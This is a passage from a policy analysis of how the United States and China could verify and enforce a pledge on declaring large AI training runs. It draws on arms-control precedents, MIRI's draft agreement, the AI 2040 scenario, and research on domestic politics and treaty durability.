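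The other dispute concerned the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. According to American intelligence, Russia tested a missile called the 9M729 at long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher at less than 500 kilometres. Either test might look legal alone, but together they gave Russia a forbidden weapon. A state could use the same trick by splitting a training run into parts that each fall below the threshold.

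American officials raised the missile with Russia in 2013 and in 2014 publicly accused it of breaking the treaty. Russia denied this, later said the missile's range was only 480 kilometres, and accused the United States of violations of its own. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so American officials relied on intelligence they were reluctant to publish. By early 2017 Russia had begun to deploy the missile. The United States imposed sanctions on two Russian companies that December and left the treaty in August 2019. Scher and colleagues note that Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer observe the treaty either.

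Both disputes lasted about six years, but they ended differently. The radar was unfinished in 1983, so the Soviet Union could still reverse the breach before it gained anything. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, also wanted a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, which Washington refused to conclude while the radar stood. Russia had a working missile and no comparable agreement to lose. The only large penalty the United States could still impose was to abandon the treaty, which also freed Russia from its limits.

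An AI breach would probably resemble the missile more than the radar, because the developer can copy a finished model and nobody can easily prove that every copy has been deleted. It would also happen much faster. In six years, 100,000 H100s could complete about 75 training runs of 10^26 FLOP. Daley writes that monitors who detect a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model have provided "information, not a warning". He therefore wants evidence during training, a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties agreed in advance.

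### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed published enforcement scheme is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) released in November 2025. It is meant to stop any state from building artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction. The draft's limits on training, chips and research might last for decades, and Scher and colleagues expect states to reach them in stages. The pledge in the running example resembles their second stage, in which the two countries tell each other about their most important AI systems and give notice of large training runs.

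In the full agreement, a suspected breach would lead to the following steps:

1. The state with a concern notifies the other, which must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
2. If this fails, the state can go to an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. The council can order a challenge inspection, and the suspected state must open the site within 24 hours.
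3. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend force.
4. As a last resort, a member can take "Protective Actions" against a project that threatens to produce superintelligence. These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips, and military strikes on data centres.

If the council acted immediately, inspectors could enter a suspected site about six days after the first complaint, early enough to interrupt a 29-day training run. Scher and colleagues borrow much of the procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives a state up to ten days just to answer a request for clarification.

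The council's voting rule is a much greater obstacle. Every positive decision needs consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory or a finding against itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote to stop it, and the accused state has no vote. Even so, no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

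Force is the only step that doesn't require the council's prior consent. A state that believes it has credible evidence may act first, and the council reviews the action afterwards. The acting state must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop. Other members promise not to retaliate if the action is proportionate. So if China blocked an inspection, the United States would have to choose between imposing sanctions and resorting to sabotage or attack, without an agreed judgement on whether there had been a breach.

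Scher and colleagues cite precedents including the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the cyberattack discovered in 2010 on Iran's centrifuges, and the strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. None of these targets belonged to a country with nuclear weapons. An American president would be far more reluctant to bomb a data centre in China, and a promise of non-retaliation would offer little protection after an attack. Scher and colleagues argue that stating the threat openly strengthens deterrence and allows the agreement to limit the use of force.

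Countries could also disable a violator's chips by less violent means. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let each country permanently shut down the other's clusters, or chips could stop working unless several countries regularly renewed the chips' licences. Such a response could take effect within hours. However, each country would be giving its rival the power to cripple its economy, and a false alarm or a stolen key could cause the same damage.

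### Plan A

*AI 2040* goes further in this direction. It comes from the AI Futures Project, an American research group that writes detailed scenarios of how AI might develop. In its scenario, "Plan A", the two governments deliberately enter "a regime of mutually assured compute destruction". The phrase echoes the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction and suggests that each side could destroy the other's AI chips if the agreement broke down. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) recommend the plan rather than predict it. They think superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030.

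In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop developing new models but keep using existing ones. Most other countries join by 2030. Development then resumes slowly, with a limit at the level of the best human experts, according to ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*. From 2035 to 2039, governments hold AI at that level while researchers work on making more powerful systems safe, and from 2040 they gradually lift the limit.

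To verify this later pause, Gan writes, each country would declare its compute, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Developers could train models only in audited clusters and would publish their research. This openness would help monitors recognise secret work, but it would also spread the research to a rival faster before the pause. The pause would last five years, more than three times as long as cooperation holds in Gan's baseline example. Plan A would therefore need cheaper monitoring, a slower build-up of chips or a stronger deterrent than he assumes.

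The threat to destroy chips might supply that deterrent. In the earlier calculation, a 22% chance of detection was enough to deter a state from cheating if it would lose its chips as well as the pause. But both countries' civilian AI also depends on chips, so a government might hesitate to destroy its rival's if it expected to lose its own in return. During a crisis, each side might also fear that the other would strike first. Larsen (2026) writes in *Plan A*, published the day after the scenario, that the group still has "tons of uncertainty" about the best strategy.

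### Penalties in proportion

A government is unlikely to bomb a data centre, or even abandon a useful agreement, over one training run that a developer declared late. If those are the only penalties, its rival can expect to get away with small breaches. Daley therefore proposes graduated consequences, such as more intrusive inspections or the suspension of access to each other's markets, and prior agreement between the two governments on what counts as a significant breach.

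The states in the running example could use a ladder of this kind:

- For a late or incomplete declaration, the state corrects the record and hands over the training logs.
- For an undeclared run at a declared site, it accepts more frequent inspections and more meters for a year.
- For an undeclared data centre, it opens the site, registers the chips and loses access to some of the other state's chips or cloud services until inspectors have finished.
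- For repeated concealment, the other state stops sharing its own declarations and treats the pledge as void.

The lower steps are easy to reverse, so a state could take them on fairly weak evidence. Extra inspections would also produce better evidence, either clearing the accused state or strengthening the case against it. Threatening to restrict market access is more useful than threatening to leave the pledge, since a state that doesn't value the pledge enough to keep it won't much mind losing it. But trade penalties also hurt the country that imposes them, and companies that depend on the other market would lobby against them. China also has less access to lose because it already faces American limits on advanced chips.

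Penalties this mild would not deter a government that expected a decisive advantage. As the earlier table shows, deterring a state that would suffer moderate sanctions but keep much of its lead requires a 58% chance of detection, and deterring one that would suffer only criticism requires 88%. The ladder suits a reporting pledge, where a state has less to gain from cheating.

### Who judges the evidence

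An alarm is often weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a state cheats in a given year. Monitors catch 32% of cheats, the level that deters in Gan's example, and falsely accuse 2% of honest states. The chance that an accused state really is cheating is then:

(0.05 × 0.32) / (0.05 × 0.32 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 46%

More than half of the accusations would be false, even with a low error rate. Somebody has to decide whether such evidence justifies a penalty, and the two governments will have opposite interests in that decision.

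Daley argues that technical experts can't settle this alone. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year as part of a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. The numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept, not a calculation by seismologists. The talks failed, and the treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

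Politicians can also exploit real uncertainty. A country can muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a test ban assumed this would be easy and concluded that no ban was safe. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and keep the test secret. Daley expects the same argument over compute, with critics citing each possible way to hide a training run as proof that the agreement is worthless.

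His remedy is to test methods of evasion before a dispute arises. Experts would agree on what kind of cheating they were trying to detect, disclose who funded them, repeat one another's tests and publish the margins of error. A panel trusted by both governments would handle the sensitive results and release only its conclusions. A jointly run technical secretariat would then compare records of chip use with other evidence and ask for access when something looked wrong. This would narrow disputes over the facts, but the governments would still decide how to respond.

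No court could easily impose that decision on the United States or China. Scher and colleagues list an appeal to the UN Security Council among the steps to take before force, but both countries can veto its resolutions. Joint commissions failed to resolve the disputes over the radar and the missile because each side had to agree to any finding against itself. An independent panel without power to punish might be the most that either government would accept. It could still publish a finding that other countries trusted, which would make joint sanctions easier to organise.

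The states could also agree beforehand on how to interpret certain evidence. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, governments would treat any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. An accuser would therefore not have to prove intent, which was the difficulty with the Krasnoyarsk radar. A reporting pledge could use a simpler rule, under which a state would be in breach if it refused to explain a large gap in its chip records within an agreed time.

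### A leader that expects to win for good

All of this assumes that both countries would rather have an agreement than a race. As Daley points out, a leading country that expects a lasting monopoly may prefer the race, and verification can't give it an interest in restraint.

Under Gan's payoffs, such a leader's choice depends on how likely it thinks a race is to end in catastrophe. Suppose it expects 90% of the control if it races but only half if it pauses. The pause is then worth 2.5. If the race carries a 40% chance of catastrophe, racing is worth 0.6 × (1 + 3.6) − 0.8, or about 2.0, so the leader should accept the pause. If the risk is only 20%, racing is worth 2.9 and it should refuse. The two options are equal at a risk of about 28%. Two officials who agreed on the size of the lead could therefore disagree about whether to accept the pause because they estimated the risk differently.

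Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, so the winner of a race would lose everything along with everyone else. They think even a 10% chance of human extinction should persuade governments. In the calculation above, a 10% risk from racing would not be enough, because the leader values control far more than survival. A government that cared more about its citizens' survival than about its share of power would reach a different answer.

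Another reply is that the monopoly might never come. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A leak, a theft or one good idea could erase a lead that short. But the leader's confidence could grow quickly if its AI systems began to speed up its research.

The follower also has ways to stop the leader from winning. According to ITmedia's account of Plan A, countries that feared domination would have strong reasons to attack the leader's data centres before it could deploy a superintelligence. A leader that took this threat seriously would expect to gain less from a race. But this deterrent relies on the threat of a war that an agreement is supposed to prevent, and a confident leader might hide and defend its data centres in response.

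These replies are strongest while the lead is small and uncertain, which is also when rivals are most alike and have the least time to respond if one of them breaks a pause. A state with a long, secure lead could tolerate slower detection, but it would have less reason to sign. A reporting pledge has better prospects than a pause in both situations, because it lets the leader keep developing AI and requires it to give up only some of its secrecy.

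## Domestic politics and the durability of a pledge

The deterrence calculations treat each country as a single decision-maker with fixed preferences. Real governments have legislatures, rival ministries and changes of leader, so a pledge can fail even while it still serves the country that made it. Each state in the running example therefore has to assess the other's politics as well as its data centres.

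### Bargaining at home and abroad

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game. Governments bargain with each other, and each also bargains with those at home whose consent it needs, such as legislators, ministries and interest groups. The agreements those groups would accept form the government's win-set. Two governments can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

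His opening example is the Bonn summit of 1978, where West Germany and Japan agreed to stimulate their economies and the United States promised to let its domestic oil price rise to the world level. In each country, some officials already wanted the policy that foreigners were asking for but had been losing the argument at home. The summit gave them the extra support they needed to win it. A compute pledge could work the same way if officials who wanted companies to report large training runs could argue that a rival would adopt the same rule only in exchange.

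A small win-set helps a negotiator, who can claim that the legislature would never accept further concessions. It also raises the risk of what Putnam calls involuntary defection, when a leader makes a promise in good faith but can't get it ratified. He thought the American separation of powers strengthened American negotiators but made foreign governments warier of dealing with them.

Failed ratification does not always end cooperation. Jimmy Carter signed the SALT II treaty on long-range nuclear weapons in 1979, and although the Senate never voted on it, the United States and the Soviet Union broadly kept to its limits until 1986. A government's win-set, the range of deals it could get ratified at home, is also hard to observe in advance. A government can exaggerate the opposition it faces, and an analyst who blames a failed deal on a narrow win-set may have no evidence that it was narrow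 except the failure itself.

Ratification also depends on who asks for it. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz argue in *The Ratification Premium* (2018) that legislators trust an arms agreement more when a hawkish president proposes it, because hawks aren't known for wanting agreements regardless of the terms. Doves can still win ratification, but they have to make concessions to get it. Barack Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex while seeking votes for the New START treaty. The Senate approved the treaty in 2010 by 71 votes to 26, with 13 Republicans in favour.

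### Punishment by voters and elites

A leader who breaks a public promise may lose support at home. James Fearon called this loss an audience cost in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). He was studying military crises, where a leader who backs down from a threat looks weak or incompetent. Because backing down would hurt the leader at home, the opponent has some reason to believe the threat. Fearon suggested that democracies have an advantage here because their voters can punish leaders more easily.

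Michael Tomz tested the idea on more than 1,000 Americans in a survey experiment published in 2007. Some read about a president who stayed out of a foreign conflict, and others read about one who threatened to intervene and then did nothing. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher in the second group, although the conflict ended the same way in both cases.

Autocrats can also have domestic audiences. Jessica Weeks argued in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) that senior party members or officers can often remove a leader, and that foreign governments can often see this. She found that targets resisted military threats from single-party regimes about as often as threats from democracies. They resisted more often when the threats came from personalist dictators, who control the people who might remove them. China counted as a single-party regime in that research, but it abolished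 the limit on presidential terms in 2018, and Xi Jinping took a third term as party leader in 2022. A foreign government might now reasonably place China closer to the personalist group.

Other scholars doubt that audience costs matter much. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard (2011) found that leaders in crises usually avoid threats they can't escape, and that the public cares more about the policy than about consistency. Marc Trachtenberg (2012) examined about a dozen crises between great powers and found little sign that audience costs decided any of them. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser (2012) showed that many disputes in the standard data contained no explicit threat, and that democracies had no clear advantage in the disputes that did.

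Breaking an agreement also differs from abandoning a threat. In a survey experiment on trade policy published in 2014, Stephen Chaudoin found that people without firm views on trade cared whether a policy broke an international agreement, while those with firm views hardly did. Few voters have views on reporting thresholds for AI training, so a leader caught breaking the pledge in the example might lose some support. But voters can't punish a secret breach until someone reveals it, and the leader could answer that the other side had cheated first.

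### Changes of leader

A new leader may not feel bound by a predecessor's promise, but McGillivray and Smith (2000) point out that turnover can also repair relations. In their theory, other governments punish the leader who cheated rather than the country, refusing to cooperate until someone else takes office. Citizens who can easily remove a leader then have a reason to replace one whom other governments refuse to deal with, which gives leaders a stronger reason to keep their promises.

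Whether a new leader keeps a predecessor's pledge may depend on who put the new leader in power. Brett Ashley Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel (2009) studied alliances between pairs of states from 1919 to 1989. In non-democracies, a leader who drew support from different groups than the previous one was more likely to break an alliance. In democracies, such a change made no clear difference, perhaps because legislatures and bureaucracies slow reversals. This is mildly reassuring about the United States, but alliances usually have broad support and a ratified text, and a pledge announced at a summit may have neither.

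### Exposure by the press, courts and whistleblowers

Domestic institutions can also reveal a breach that foreign inspectors would miss. After the attacks of September 2001, the CIA ran secret prisons abroad. The Washington Post reported their existence in November 2005. In June 2006 the US Supreme Court ruled that part of the Geneva Conventions protected detainees in the conflict with al-Qaeda. George W. Bush acknowledged the CIA programme that September.

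This took more than three years from the first secret detentions, far too long to give warning of a training run that lasts a month. Courts also have limited power to enforce a pledge. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that some treaty obligations bind the United States internationally but can't be enforced in its own courts unless Congress passes a law to give them effect. An American judge could do little about a broken compute pledge that was only a statement by two presidents.

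Still, a government that expects journalists and staff to talk runs a higher risk when it cheats. American officials might worry that nobody inside China could safely expose a breach, and Chinese officials could reply that American secrecy had worked well enough for years.

### Whether democracies keep their promises better

The statistical evidence is divided, partly because researchers have measured different things. In *Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation*, Leeds (1999) argues that democratic leaders find it harder to abandon a promise, while autocrats can adjust more easily when circumstances change. She predicted that two democracies, or two autocracies, would cooperate more than a mixed pair, and data on relations between pairs of states from 1953 to 1978 supported this. The United States and China are a mixed pair. *Beneath the Surface*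 (Davis and Leeds 1999) covers the same years and treats the peace among democracies as only the most visible effect of domestic politics on foreign relations.

Trade agreements show a stronger democratic effect. Mansfield, Milner and Rosendorff (2002), in *Why Democracies Cooperate More*, found that after the Second World War pairs of democracies were roughly four times as likely as pairs of autocracies to form a preferential trade deal. Their explanation is that voters can't tell whether a bad economy is the leader's fault, but an agreement lets other countries announce publicly when the leader breaks the rules, so an honest leader benefits from signing. This would apply to compute only if findings of a breach became public, because voters would learn nothing from an inspectorate that reported in secret to two governments.

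The best evidence on whether states keep the agreements they sign comes from military alliances. Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara Mitchell (2000) compared alliance texts with what states did in wars between 1816 and 1944, and found that states honoured their specific obligations about three-quarters of the time. In a 2003 study of the same period, Leeds found that democracies were less likely than other states to break their alliance obligations.

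Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch reached the opposite conclusion in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (2004). Using data on alliances and wars, they found that democracies were less likely to fight alongside an ally. They argue that majorities shift, so the voters who must bear the burden of a war may not be the ones who favoured the alliance. Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of reliability. Leeds asked whether a state did what its treaty required in the circumstances, and many treaties do not require an ally to fight in every war.

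Compliance records are also subject to selection effects. If democratic leaders expect greater political damage from breaking a promise, they will make fewer promises and word them more narrowly. A good record may then reflect how little a state promised. A compute pledge that required almost nothing of either government would make both governments' records look good in the same way.

None of this research covers agreements to declare or inspect technology, and the differences between regime types are averages over many states, so the studies are a weak guide to how one American administration or one Chinese leader will behave. A rival can judge that better by looking at the form of the promise and who can undo it.

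### A treaty, an executive agreement or a political pledge

An American president could make the pledge in the example in several ways. A 1961 law requires a treaty or an act of Congress for any agreement that obliges the United States to limit its armaments in a militarily significant way. A promise to declare training runs would not limit armaments, so a president could probably make it alone.

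| Form | Approval it needs | How a later president can end it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators voting | By giving notice under the treaty's terms, in practice without asking the Senate | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, approved 88 to 2 in 1972, ended in 2002 |
| Executive agreement | The president alone, or a majority in both houses of Congress | By giving notice, though any law that Congress passed stays in force | Paris climate agreement, joined in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021, left again in 2026 |
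| Political pledge | The president alone | By announcement, at any time | Iran nuclear deal, made in 2015, abandoned in 2018 |

The United States can leave a treaty much more easily than it can enter one. The Constitution does not explain how to withdraw, and in 1979 the Supreme Court declined to rule on whether President Carter needed the Senate's consent to end a defence treaty with Taiwan. Even so, treaties lasted longer than executive agreements in Julian Nyarko's 2019 study of thousands of American agreements concluded between 1982 and 2012. He controlled for subject matter, but presidents may still have chosen the treaty form for the promises they expected to last. The Senate vote probably matters mainly as evidence, since the next president is less likely to want to break a promise that 67 senators have supported.

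The Iran deal had no such support. Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its nuclear programme and accept close inspection in return for sanctions relief. The Obama administration told Congress that the deal was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement, and that nobody had signed it. In March 2015, before the text was finished, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke the deal. That September, 58 of 100 senators voted to advance a resolution of disapproval, two short of the 60 they needed.

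Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018. International inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments, except that it had twice slightly and briefly exceeded the limit on heavy water. Trump's main complaints were that the deal's limits would expire and that it didn't cover missiles or Iran's conduct in the region. The day after his announcement, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency repeated that Iran was carrying out its commitments. Verification of Iran's behaviour had worked, but the threat to the deal came from the United States.

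Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, then began to exceed them in July 2019. When Joe Biden's administration began trying to revive the deal in 2021, Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave again, and American officials answered that they could not legally give one. Cooperation did not simply resume under the new president, although McGillivray and Smith's theory would suggest that it should. Iran had learned from Trump's withdrawal that the American system would let a later president leave too.

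Defenders of the withdrawal can fairly reply that Iran knew all this when it agreed, and that a foreign government takes a calculated risk when it accepts a promise that one president makes over the objections of Congress. That risk gives Beijing a good reason to discount any compute pledge that rests on a summit statement alone.

### Washington after the midterms

In September 2026 Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to the Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026). That safeguard depends entirely on who holds his office. Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, counted the statement as his third rejection of calls for AI safety rules in three days. The Straits Times reported that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen there would never be a problem "as long as you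 and I are in charge of things". Trump has two years left in office, so by its own terms this assurance covers about eight quarterly declarations.

The elections of 3 November changed what the president can get through Congress. Democrats took nine Senate seats from Republicans, their biggest midterm gain there since 1958 according to The New Indian Express's *Democrats flipped nine US Senate seats* (2026), and will hold a 56–44 majority from January. In the House, they had 257 seats by 18 November, with seven undecided, according to ABC Color's *Los demócratas logran la mayor ventaja en el Senado desde 2010* (2026).

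If every senator votes, a treaty needs 67 votes, so 56 Democrats would need 11 Republicans to join them. Most legislation needs 60 votes to end debate, so they would need four Republicans. To pass a law over Trump's veto, Congress would need two-thirds of both houses, and House Democrats would be at least 26 votes short even if they won all seven remaining seats.

A treaty is more achievable than it seems from these numbers. In 1988, a Democratic Senate approved Ronald Reagan's treaty on intermediate-range missiles by 93 votes to 5. A Republican president who sought a compute treaty might persuade enough of his own party to support it. But Trump has shown no wish to seek one, and Congress can't make a treaty without him.

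After the Democratic victory, Congress could support a pledge but also make it harder to negotiate. Former Vice President Kamala Harris has called for a federal AI oversight body and an international agreement that includes China, according to EURweb's *Trump Says He's the AI Guardrail*. But William Yang of the International Crisis Group told The Straits Times that Democrats would press for stricter controls on chip exports. Beijing regards those controls as an attempt to contain it. Yun Sun of the Stimson Center told VOA that she expects hearings and investigations to complicate policy without changing China's basic view of the United States, because the White House still makes the main decisions.

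The Trump administration has sometimes been divided over chip policy. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips remotely, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured a less restrictive approach. Bessent won, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). Commerce published the new rule, but its text records that Commerce drafted it on orders from the Treasury and the National Security Council, wording that Prensa Libre's *La crisis de Nvidia pone al descubierto la creciente división* (2026) calls unusual.

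Hours later Trump told reporters that he understood "both sides" and would make a decision (Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman, 2026, *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House*). A Chinese official would have had trouble telling whether the rule was settled policy. The administration also gave conflicting signals in May, when Trump described a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan as a bargaining chip with China and his secretary of state then told Congress that such sales were not open to negotiation (Hindustan Times, *Trump's Advisers Are at War Over China Ahead of Xi Summit*).

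No single American agency could carry out a compute pledge. The best testers of advanced models work at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Asia Society notes that the center has no power over model releases and that companies work with it only voluntarily. In April 2026 the White House forced out the center's new director four days after he started. The security agencies have more authority but less experience testing models, and the Treasury, which leads the talks with China, has only a small AI staff. Asia Society partly blames this gap for the collapse of the 2024 Geneva channel. Generalist diplomats and White House staff ran the channel, so nobody in a permanent technical agency had a reason to keep it going.

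### Who speaks for Beijing

A Chinese leader can commit the country without the 67 Senate votes that a US treaty needs. In Putnam's terms, Xi has a large win-set, meaning a wide range of deals he could get approved at home, which makes an agreement easier to reach. The same freedom lets him abandon the agreement without a legislative fight, and foreign governments would see little of the debate beforehand. But no election will replace him in two years, so a promise he values may outlast the American one.

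Authority is less unified below the top. Asia Society lists at least eight bodies with a claim on AI policy:

- The Cyberspace Administration clears AI services for public use.
- The National Development and Reform Commission plans data centres.
- The industry ministry sets technical standards.
- The science ministry funds research.
- The foreign ministry conducts talks on AI governance.
- The ministries of public security and state security cover cybercrime and intelligence.
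- The armed forces follow commercial AI through a channel of their own.

The foreign ministry would probably sign or deliver a declaration of training runs, but it has neither the rank nor the budget to make others supply the figures. A declaration could therefore omit military chips even if the diplomats who delivered it believed it was complete. When China destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile on 11 January 2007, it did not confirm the test for 12 days, and some foreign analysts concluded that its foreign ministry had not known about the test in advance.

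In China, few people outside the government could correct a false declaration. The party controls the courts and censors the press. Jiang Yanyong, a doctor, became a national hero in 2003 for exposing the undercounting of SARS cases, but the authorities detained him the following year after he criticised the killings of 1989. Some respected Chinese scientists do work on AI safety with foreign colleagues. Asia Society considers them the most likely source of technical trust between the two countries but notes that none has formal authority to negotiate.

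Critics of China's record on pledges can point to several cases. In 2015 Xi said beside Obama that China had no intention of militarising the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, but by 2018 American officials were reporting missiles there. China called the weapons defensive. During the same visit, both leaders promised not to support the theft of trade secrets by hacking. Intrusions by Chinese groups fell steeply around that time, according to the security company FireEye, though the decline had begun earlier. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. Under the trade deal of January 2020, China bought less than 60% of the American exports it had agreed to buy over two years.

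Defenders point out that the pandemic disrupted the trade deal within weeks of its signing, and they also have better examples. In 1997 China promised to start no new nuclear cooperation with Iran, and it largely kept that promise. In *Reluctant Restraint*, Evan Medeiros traced China's arms-export policy from 1980 to 2004. He found that its commitments became stricter and its compliance improved, often under American pressure, with faster progress on nuclear exports than on missiles. A 2018 Cato Institute review of China's disputes at the World Trade Organization (WTO) concluded that China had moved towards opening its market in nearly all the completed cases. The US Trade Representative is much more critical, arguing that China obeys individual rulings while keeping the policies behind them.

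China seems to have kept its promises best when they were specific and other countries could check them, as with a reactor sale or a WTO ruling. Its record is worse on loosely worded assurances about secret or military activity. A declaration of training runs includes a precise number, which helps, but outsiders find the activity hard to observe. Chinese officials can make similar complaints about the United States, starting with its withdrawal from the Iran deal.

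### Three inspections or seven

Domestic politics also determines how much verification a government demands, a point Daley takes from Nancy Gallagher, a historian of nuclear verification. A simple calculation shows why seismologists could not have settled the 1963 dispute over whether there should be three or seven inspections a year.

Suppose that seismometers recorded 50 unexplained tremors in the Soviet Union in a year, of which ten were secret nuclear tests, and that inspectors chose sites at random. Three inspections would have a 50% chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have an 81% chance. If only one of the 50 was a test, the chances would be 6% and 14%. A president could not work out from these figures whether a 50% chance was enough to deter Moscow, nor could a Soviet leader work out whether four more visits by foreigners were too many.

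John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev both needed support at home. The United States had first asked for about 20 inspections a year and later lowered this to seven, partly because seismologists had learned to recognise more earthquakes. Kennedy still needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and many senators thought seven too few. Khrushchev told an American visitor in April 1963 that he had persuaded his ministers to accept three because he believed an American negotiator had indicated that three would be enough. When the United States asked for more, he felt he had been made to look foolish and would not go back to his ministers. The negotiator denied having named so low a number.

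The treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground passed the Senate by 80 votes to 19. To win over his military chiefs, Kennedy promised an active programme of underground testing and better ways of detecting foreign tests. In 1999 the Senate rejected a complete test ban by 51 votes to 48, and doubts about verification were again among the main objections.

Senators considering a compute pledge would face the same kind of choice. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of detection was enough to deter a breach, but a government that wanted to limit a cheat's chance of success to 10% needed a 90% chance of detection. An opponent could call the first figure reckless and a supporter could call the second too expensive, even if they agreed on every measurement. Tighter checks would also require more access to sensitive sites, so the rival might refuse them, and opponents could then cite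 the refusal as evidence of bad faith.

The early testing that Daley recommends has a precedent. Starting in the 1970s, an international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods later used in the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley sees this as proof that technical work can come before political agreement, though he thinks AI needs cycles far shorter than 20 years. But even after that preparation, the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999.

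### Binding the next government

An American president or Chinese leader cannot stop a successor from breaking a pledge, but can make breaking it slower, more visible or less attractive.

A law that required American companies to report large training runs would survive a change of president, and repealing it would normally take 60 votes in the Senate. Congress could also restrict withdrawal from an international pledge. In December 2023 it barred presidents from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, though no court has tested whether that is constitutional. Governments sometimes sign international agreements to lock in reforms at home, and Kiesow Cortez proposes that the number of players able to veto policy affects how far they do so. An administration that favoured AI reporting rules might therefore want a pledge to protect them from its successors.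 In China a law would add less, since the party that would have to obey it also controls the courts.

**Investment in monitoring.** Once countries have paid for meters and shared data centres, continuing is cheap for a new government. The money already spent gives it no direct reason to continue, because it can't get that money back. In Gan's example, the price is 27 per monthly finding, and each country would pay for at most 0.056 findings a month. If two-thirds of that price went on equipment at the start, the running price would be 9, and either country would go on paying for up to 0.167 findings a month. The agreement would then remain worth keeping until the response window fell to about 2.3 months, instead of 6.9. The countries would still have to judge the whole cost worthwhile before they began.

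Monitoring equipment also makes withdrawal conspicuous. When Iran removed 27 of the inspectors' cameras in June 2022, it was public knowledge within a day. But the removal was quick and easy, so installed monitors give warning of a withdrawal without doing much to prevent it.

**Reciprocal steps.** Under the Iran deal, Iran shipped out most of its enriched uranium and took apart about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges before it received the main relief from sanctions. The United States could restore the sanctions with a signature, while Iran needed years to rebuild. A better-balanced pledge would divide the exchange into small, equal parts. If the states in the example swapped declarations every month, a government that walked away would gain at most one month of its rival's information without giving its own. In tariff talks in 2026, Beijing similarly tied larger farm purchases to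 tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction. Small steps may never begin if each side waits for the other, and initial accounts of the Shenzhen summit gave no starting date for the tariff cuts, according to The Straits Times.

A pledge is easier to believe if its term is short and renewable. A ten-year pledge would span at least two American inaugurations. If each brought a 30% chance of withdrawal, the pledge would have at most a 49% chance of lasting its full term. With a two-year pledge, a rival has to believe much less, and a government that dislikes the pledge can let it lapse without breaking its word. Renewal also gives both sides a regular occasion to lower an outdated threshold. A president may not need another Senate vote if the original text provides for extension, as it did when Biden and Vladimir Putin extended New START by five years in 2021.

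Frequent deadlines give each side more chances to threaten not to renew. China renewed its suspension of some tariffs on American goods in November 2026 for only two months, and the wider trade truce has its own deadline on 10 January, so either side can soon make that threat. New START expired in February 2026 with no treaty to follow it. A two-year compute pledge that began in January 2027 would expire in the same month as Trump's term, and a new administration would have to renew it in its first days or lose it. If the pledge ran until the autumn of 2029 instead, the new administration would have most of a year to assess how useful the declarations were before deciding whether to renew.

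## Control over companies, cloud customers and chip traders

Even a pledge that outlasts the leaders who made it binds only governments, and companies own most of the chips. Suppose a company in one of the two example states trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the government leaves the run out of its declaration. The government may not have known about the run. It may have suspected something but had no legal power to make the company answer. Or it may have avoided asking, so that it could truthfully claim to have no record. The remedy could be better reporting in the first case, a new law in the second and a penalty in the third.

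### When a state answers for a company

International law does not normally treat a company's conduct as an act of its home state. In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission completed a set of articles on state responsibility, which courts generally follow. Under these articles, private conduct counts as the state's own in a few situations:

- The law gives the company governmental authority, as when a private firm runs a prison.
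- The company acts on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control.
- The state later acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own.

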